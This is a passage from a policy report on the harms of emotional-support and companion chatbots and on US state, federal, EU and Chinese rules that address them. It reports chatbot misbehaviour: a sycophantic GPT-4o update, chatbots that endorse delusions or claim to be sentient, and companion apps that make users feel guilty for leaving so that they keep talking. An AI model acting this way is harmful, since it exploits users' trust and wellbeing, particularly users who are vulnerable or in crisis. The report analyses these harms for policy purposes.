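2. She has to recognise what it is for. When Frik's team gave people an imaginary problem that seemed serious, some ignored the thumbs-down icon because they took it for a simple vote. Some wanted to tell the chatbot instead, but a complaint typed into the chat may never reach the company's staff.
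3. She has to choose a category. The lists always covered the quality of the answer but only sometimes covered harm. If she ticks "not helpful", her complaint may end up among complaints about bad recipes.
4. Someone has to read it. The company may only count it.
5. It has to reach the right company. If she was using an app built on another company's model, the app's owner may not pass it on.
6. Engineers have to reproduce the fault, which is difficult if they don't know which version she used or the company has since changed it.
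7. The company has to decide to fix it.

Even a complaint that gets this far may have little influence if it becomes one vote among many. A written description of the harm is more useful because it explains what was wrong with a reply that other people may have liked.

Complaints can work, as they did when many people complained at once about the sycophantic GPT-4o update and OpenAI withdrew it. But there seems to be no public record of a single user's complaint about a side effect leading to a change.

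Frik's team worked with eBay and tested their own feedback form on 13 eBay users with shopping-related problems. Companies may route complaints about a suicidal crisis differently, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell. They could help by giving every report of harm a reference number and later telling the user what they did about it. Until then, users should save the conversation and note the date so that they can also report a serious injury to someone outside the company.

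### Users acting together

People who get no answer from a company often turn to each other. Zhu and colleagues studied how they do this on two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers, about the risks of AI in general, and r/ChatbotAddiction, about compulsive use. With the help of language models, they identified 14 themes in 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025, gave each post one main theme and grouped the themes into five dimensions. They used other software to estimate the emotions in each post.

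Difficulty with self-regulation was the largest dimension, with 38.57% of posts. It includes addiction, relapse, coping and harm to mental health. These posts had the highest average levels of sadness and disgust. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. Others grieved or felt manipulated when an update changed a companion's behaviour.

Recovery and support was the main theme of 153 posts, and coping strategies were the main theme of another 72. One person had deleted AI and social media apps and was rebuilding a routine that included exercise and time with other people. Users also warned each other about risks and proposed rules for disclosing AI use. Many resisted being treated as irrational, even while describing their distress.

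The percentages are uncertain. The themes add up to 1,185 posts, fewer than half of the 2,428, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 38.57% also depends on how many posts came from each forum, since a forum about addiction will contain more posts about addiction. The study can't show whether taking part in the forums helps people recover. Forums can make things worse for some readers. One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk.

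Support groups for people harmed by chatbots offer company to those whose friends may not understand what happened, but no trial seems to have tested whether the groups aid recovery. They have helped research by supplying many of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed.

Users can also pressure companies, though not always toward safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. This spared some people a sudden loss. But the audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-4o was more harmful than GPT-5 on ChatGPT's public page. A company that gives users notice and time to adjust can respect their attachment without keeping a riskier model indefinitely.

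### How much to ask of users

There is a strong case for leaving these decisions to adults. An adult who talks to a companion chatbot every night usually knows better than its maker whether they would otherwise be with a friend or alone. Adults are free to make many other choices that leave them lonelier, and a company that overrides them can be wrong about what is good for them. Zhu's team argue that giving users more control may protect them better than discouraging use.

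In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) extends some of this freedom to families. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, prefers parental controls and digital literacy lessons to bans or compulsory time limits, because families and children differ. A critic quoted by Consumer Reports objects that such controls make parents manage a risk that the company should have removed.

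Personal responsibility protects users only while they can still judge what a chatbot tells them. Dohnány and colleagues explain that this is hard even for healthy users, because they typically underestimate how much a chatbot flatters them and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. People with psychosis also tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence. By the time the man with the suspicious neighbours most needs to check the chatbot's claims, he may no longer doubt them, so the company has to provide a safeguard that works even if he doesn't check.

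It is reasonable to expect most adults to check important answers and choose their own settings if the company makes the default settings safe and is honest about the risks. Adults can choose a flattering companion, but not one that endorses delusions. Whether a court would let a company blame a user's misuse is a separate question.

Teenagers should get more choice as they grow older, but their safety shouldn't depend on a parent finding the right settings. Companies can protect them without a total ban. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users of companion apps supported limits on sexual content for teenagers but objected to abrupt restrictions that also removed comfort and creative play. Companies should therefore block dangerous uses by default and warn teenagers before taking away a companion they rely on.

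Someone in a crisis shouldn't have to do anything to make the chatbot safe, but a choice they made earlier may still help them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to decide within an hour whether to send the contact a short alert, which includes none of the chat.

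This respects adults' freedom better than contacting a relative they didn't choose. But it doesn't help people who never set it up or have nobody to name, and a user can remove the contact at any time, even during a crisis. It also covers only self-harm, so the man's sister would get no alert about his delusion. OpenAI published its description the day the feature began rolling out, so it includes no evidence of whether the alerts work.

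An adult who asks a chatbot for a recipe in the evening can be thinking about suicide later that night. Age and account settings can't show that change, so the chatbot's crisis safeguards have to respond to what the person writes.

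## Writing and enforcing rules for chatbots

A law can require crisis safeguards from every chatbot company, including those that wouldn't add them voluntarily. American states have been especially active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had laws on consumer chatbots by June. In an earlier count, Democrats had introduced 53% of the bills and Republicans 46%, according to the Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026).

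Legislators have to decide which chatbots a law covers, whom it protects, what it requires and who enforces it. Five state laws show that the wording matters. The laws in Illinois, New York and California are already in force. Washington and Oregon enacted theirs in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

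### Which chatbots the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because ChatGPT can remember users and many people confide in it, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is broader because it leaves out the phrase about social needs.

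*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company might therefore avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions, even if people still confided in its chatbot. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which gives the maker of a general-purpose assistant a good argument that the law doesn't apply. The invented woman who wrote to a chatbot at three in the morning might have legal protection in California but not in New York.

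The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) repeats New York's three features almost word for word. But it exempts productivity software only if the software operates solely for such purposes, so an assistant that people also use for company would be harder to exempt.

Illinois regulates therapy rather than a type of chatbot. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy and bars companies from providing or advertising it through AI. A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments or keep records, but not to talk to clients or detect their emotions. The law is less clear about a general-purpose assistant that comforts a depressed person without calling this therapy. At least one specialised therapy chatbot has reduced symptoms in a randomised trial, so the law could leave people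 worse off if those who can't get such a chatbot turn to an assistant that nobody has tested as a treatment.

### Whom the law protects

The crisis rules in the four companion laws protect users of all ages, but most of the other safeguards apply only to minors. A company therefore has to know which users are minors.

Nora, the invented 15-year-old, gave a false birth year. California's extra protections apply when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, so the operator of her app could say it didn't know. In Oregon, it is enough that the operator "has reason to believe" the user is a minor, and three months of messages about school might meet that test. Washington's protections apply if the operator knows or if the chatbot is directed to minors, so they could cover Nora despite her false birth year if the app's characters and advertising were aimed at teenagers.

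If a rule applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, companies have a reason to avoid finding out. But a rule that also applies without actual knowledge can make them collect more information about everyone. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, raised the second problem in objecting to a Hawaii bill. The bill applied when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and the group feared that even this standard would push companies to check ages or track behaviour.

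### The five laws compared

The table shows the laws as the legislatures originally passed them.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | November 2025 | August 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Covers | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, with three listed features | Therapy services | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Systems with nearly the same three features as in New York |
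| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | If users could be misled; always for known minors, with a reminder every three hours | Everyone, at the start and every three hours | None | Everyone, at the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | If users could be misled; always for minors, with a reminder every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer users to crisis services | Detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm; refer users | None | Detect them, including eating disorders; refer users; prevent encouragement | Detect them with evidence-based methods; refer users to the 988 line; intervene further if they continue |
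| Extra limits for minors | Sexual content | None | None | Sexual content and manipulative techniques | Sexual content, simulated romance or dependence, rewards for engagement, guilt at goodbyes |
| Public reporting | Protocol; yearly referrals, reported from July 2027 | None | None | Protocol and yearly referrals | Protocol and yearly referrals |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | State department, up to $10,000 per violation | State consumer protection law | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

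### Notices that a chatbot isn't human

Notices that a chatbot isn't human are the most common requirement, but they may do little to prevent dependence. Researchers at Data & Society, a research institute, spent more than a year interviewing people who use chatbots for emotional support, therapists and developers. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that the participants knew they weren't talking to a human and found comfort in the conversations anyway. Interviews can't show what share of all users know this, but for those who do, a notice can't reduce attachment by correcting a false belief.

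Some people make a different mistake and believe that the chatbot is conscious. A notice that it isn't human doesn't contradict this belief. Oregon's law requires companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to be sentient, but only in conversations with minors. The law would not help the adults in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, whose chatbots often misrepresented themselves as sentient.

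In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Disclosure could therefore weaken an unhealthy attachment, but it could also take comfort away from someone who has nobody else. The experiment tested labels on individual replies, so it doesn't show what hourly reminders do over several months.

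Washington and Oregon could provide better evidence. Starting on the same day, minors must get a reminder every hour in Washington and every three hours in Oregon. Researchers could compare how long teenagers in each state talk to chatbots and how attached to them they become. The comparison will work only if companies don't apply Washington's stricter rule in both states.

Oduro would replace one-off notices with regular reminders about a chatbot's limits, the mental health risks and the signs of dependence, including during emotional conversations. These reminders are more relevant to a user's problem than a notice that the chatbot is software. Ambrose, who generally favours lighter regulation, advises policymakers not to rely on warning labels at all. Notices cost little, so policymakers can require them while researchers test them, but they are a poor substitute for changing how a chatbot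 behaves.

### Crisis protocols and what they measure

There is much more agreement about crises. Oduro wants clear routes from a chatbot to human help, and Ambrose wants policymakers to address children's conversations about suicide. Google has opposed some wider duties, but its *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* proposes "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm.

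Oregon's protocol is the most demanding of the four. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must do more than give a helpline number, and the company must use clinical expertise to decide what happens next. This addresses a known weakness in ChatGPT, whose safeguards can become less reliable later in a conversation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires only "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and a referral when the chatbot detects them.

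All three states that require public reports count referrals but not the cases in which a chatbot should have made one, so the reports can't show how often chatbots failed to make a needed referral.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It would also have required regular independent audits. The final law still requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but they can't include the results in their report to the state, which may contain "only the information listed" in the statute.

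Detection counts can flatter a company whose detector misses most suicidal messages, but the audits in the earlier version could have exposed this.

Oregon's reports will also come too late to catch a fault like the one in GPT-4o, which lasted a few days. Each report is due by the end of December and covers the previous calendar year, so the public may not learn about a referral made in January 2027 until December 2028.

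### Age checks and bans for minors

The US Senate is considering two very different ways of protecting children. One, the GUARD Act, would ban companies from giving minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

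The CHATBOT Act, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would let children use chatbots under their parents' control. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the version they introduced in April. Children under 13 would need a "family account" with parental consent and strict default settings. The bill would also limit addictive features, ban targeted advertising to minors and have federal agencies study how chatbots affect children's mental health.

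The Senate Commerce Committee amended the CHATBOT Act and sent it to the full Senate on 5 August, with unanimous support according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Cruz had already voted for the GUARD Act, the Miami Herald reported, so at least one senator sees the two approaches as compatible. Neither bill appears to have had a vote in the full Senate. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

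The strongest argument for a ban is that it doesn't depend on parents. Nora's father didn't know which app she used, so he couldn't have chosen its settings. As introduced, the CHATBOT Act wouldn't have required a family account for her, because she was over 13. But a ban would take companions away from teenagers who benefit from them, and it could send some to general-purpose assistants or foreign apps. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, so researchers can study where they went and whether they were better off.

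A ban also needs a way to tell children from adults. As introduced in 2025, the GUARD Act would have made companies verify every user's age. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and estimates ages from their behaviour. If it mistakes 5% of adults for minors and 10% of minors for adults, it will block 4.5 million adults and let in a million minors. Asking everyone for identity documents would reduce these errors, but people would have to reveal who they are to a service they may use because it feels anonymous.

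Ambrose opposes both universal age checks and bans. The alternative is a "child flag" that a parent sets once on a child's phone or computer. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and Nora's false birth year would not have mattered if her father had set the flag. The flag is optional, though, so it would do least to protect children whose parents don't know about it or don't have time to set it up.

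Parental controls have critics too. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) opposes the Cruz and Schatz bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. There is not yet good evidence for either bans or parental controls, so it seems more sensible to ban particular features for minors, such as romantic role-play, than to ban every chatbot that can hold an emotional conversation.

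### How a rule can define dependence

To ban features that cause dependence, legislators have to say what those features are. It would be hard to define dependence by the user's condition, because a company would have to investigate each person's friendships and state of mind. Washington's law instead lists things that a chatbot must not do with minors. They include:

- prompting them to come back for emotional support;
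- praising them excessively to create attachment;
- imitating a romantic relationship;
- expressing loneliness or guilt when they want to leave;
- encouraging them to rely only on the chatbot or keep secrets from their parents;
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

Some of these are easy to test. An auditor could say goodbye to a chatbot 1,000 times and count how many replies try to make the user feel guilty. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) used a similar test and found manipulative replies to more than a third of the goodbyes it examined in popular companion apps. In the paper's experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. This is good evidence that the tactic prolongs conversations, though a longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean the user is dependent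 on the chatbot.

Other items are vaguer. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether praise is "excessive", and Washington's list ends one item with "similar forms of inappropriate emotional dependence". Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argued before the bill passed that companies need objective, testable requirements based on concrete features. This criticism of the wording is fair, but a regulator could address much of it by publishing example conversations and saying which break the rule.

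Oregon's law restricts rewards and affirmations that aim to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a minor spends with the chatbot, so a violation depends partly on the company's purpose. This protects a company whose chatbot is simply kind. But to prove the purpose, a plaintiff may need internal emails or records of what the company trained the model to do, which are hard to get before a lawsuit is well under way.

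Any rule about what a chatbot may say can also face a First Amendment challenge. Courts have struck down many state laws on children's online safety, and committee staff told Axios that they wanted the CHATBOT Act to survive such challenges. A limit on push notifications or rewards is probably safer legally than a limit on affectionate words, because it is easier to describe as a rule about product design.

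Ambrose rejects much of the reasoning behind these limits and warns policymakers against an "addiction" narrative and against making sycophancy a scapegoat. Calling heavy use an addiction does go beyond the evidence. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that a warmer chatbot increases attachment, so legislators can justify restricting tactics that exploit attachment without claiming that chatbots are addictive.

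### Should adults get the same protection?

The volunteers in the goodbye experiments were adults, yet Washington and Oregon ban the tactic only for minors. Oduro wants limits on dependence for all ages, because Data & Society's research found that chatbots can reinforce detachment from reality or worsen distress in adults too. Under Oduro's proposal, states would restrict designs that discourage people from leaving, treat reinforcing delusions as a safety failure, pay for outside tests in high-risk situations and require companies to report serious events. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from a privacy group, also treats chatbots as products that should be safe for everyone.

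Adults should be free to choose a romantic chatbot companion, but few people want it to make them feel guilty for logging off. Legislators could extend to adults the bans on chatbots that make users feel guilty for leaving or falsely claim to be sentient, without limiting affection or role-play that adults have asked for.

The European Union already protects adults from some manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Unlike the Act's rules on high-risk systems, these bans apply to general-purpose assistants and companion apps. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever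 is higher.

Article 5 is harder to apply than Washington's list, because a regulator has to show that a technique distorted behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. A single message making a user feel guilty for leaving probably wouldn't qualify, but a chatbot that systematically persuaded isolated people to cut off their relatives might.

The EU's notice rule is milder. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the same Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require hourly reminders, and a user who opens an app called ChatGPT may not need a notice.

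In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. Companies would not be allowed to design these services with the goal of replacing social contact or making users dependent. They would have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user talked explicitly about suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use the services for emotional companionship.

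The draft went further than any of the five American laws in requiring a person to step in. But to assess every user's emotions, a company must analyse a lot of private conversation, and in China it may have little power to refuse if the state asks for the results. A country with weak privacy protection should therefore be more cautious about copying the emotional assessments than about copying the two-hour reminder.

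### Who enforces the rules

California and Oregon let injured users enforce their chatbot laws by suing for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Neither law defines what counts as a single violation. If Nora's app had illegally left out its break reminder on 90 nights, a court might award $90,000 or $1,000, depending on whether it treated each night as a violation or the whole failure as one. Her family would also have to show that the missing reminders injured her.

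Washington makes a breach of its chatbot law an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can sue under the act, but private plaintiffs must show an injury to their "business or property", which Washington's courts have held doesn't include personal injury. Nora's family might recover her subscription fees under the act, but not compensation for her week in hospital. They could still bring a negligence or product liability claim.

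In New York, enforcement is up to the attorney general. Companies often prefer this arrangement because it prevents frivolous lawsuits, but the state needs enough staff to make it work. The co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told Transformer that attorneys general frequently have to ask for money to enforce such laws. Congress has moved toward the same arrangement. In August, the Senate Commerce Committee removed the private right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit manipulative design and advertising to minors, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

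Attorneys general can also act without a special chatbot law, as Kentucky's did in suing Character.AI. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies and asked for independent audits. A letter has no legal force by itself, but companies that receive one will find it harder to argue later that they could not have foreseen the harm.

The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices and order them to provide information. In September 2025, it ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers, according to the Oregon Legislative Assembly's background notes on SB 1546. These orders were part of an inquiry and were not accusations of lawbreaking. Such orders can uncover information that outside testers can't get, such as whether a company knew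 that a feature made teenagers dependent.

### Google and the state bills

Some companies try to shape these laws before they pass. In March 2026, Transformer examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's law but were easier on companies. All but the Georgia bill exempted chatbots housed within another service, an exemption that could benefit Google and Meta. They also limited victims' ability to sue, and in the strictest cases only the attorney general could enforce them. Some narrowed the definition of a known minor. Arizona's protections applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", which would leave out a child who used a chatbot without logging in.

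Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. A campaigner at the Tech Oversight Project accused technology lobbyists of supplying complete bills to legislators. The vice-president of Chamber of Progress had not seen a model bill, but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when discussing individual provisions. Google and the bills' sponsors didn't answer Transformer's questions.

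The shared exemptions and Google's public support make it likely that the company influenced at least some of the text, but they don't show who drafted it. Similar wording alone doesn't prove that a company wrote a bill, since states often copy each other, as Oregon copied New York. The exemptions are stronger evidence of coordination because Oregon's law doesn't contain them. By June, four of the six states had passed chatbot laws, although not necessarily in the form Google preferred.

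Google supports some regulation, and its own proposals include disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient and a federal ban on gamified rewards for minors. Companies also have useful knowledge about what is technically possible. But the public can't tell which parts of a bill came from a company, so legislators should publish any wording that lobbyists give them.

Legislators also removed requirements from California's law before passing it. Besides requiring the audits, an earlier version of SB 243 banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to another California Legislature analysis. Common Sense Media and the state's paediatricians supported that version, and an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed it. The timing of the changes is consistent with successful lobbying, though legislators may have had other reasons.

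### One national rule or many state rules

Ambrose warns that different state laws could become a patchwork that is expensive to follow and doesn't protect children well. Eichen and Leong find the new laws "more alike than they are different". A company could comply with the notice rules in all four companion laws by following the strictest of them everywhere. The definitions are a bigger problem, because a small developer may need a lawyer in each state to determine whether its product counts as a companion. So far, these differences are a good reason to adopt common definitions but a weak reason to stop states from making rules.

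In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome ones. Nelson Mullins' *New York laws raise the bar in addressing AI safety* explains that an executive order, unlike an act of Congress, can't override state law. The order also called for a national AI law that would leave states' child safety protections in place, but it made no such exception for protections for adults.

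Congress could override state laws directly. In March 2026, a House committee voted 28 to 24 to advance the KIDS Act, which includes rules for chatbots. Every Democrat voted against it, and Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reports that they objected to its wording on overriding state law. The full House approved a compromise package by a large majority on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Both chambers would have to pass the same text before it could become law.

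The effect on users depends on whether a federal law sets a minimum or a maximum for state protections. With a federal minimum, Washington State could keep its hourly reminders and its ban on manipulative responses when users say goodbye. A maximum would give companies one set of rules, but it could override stronger state protections before anyone knows whether they work. While there is so little evidence, a federal minimum with shared definitions would reduce companies' costs and still let states try different safeguards.
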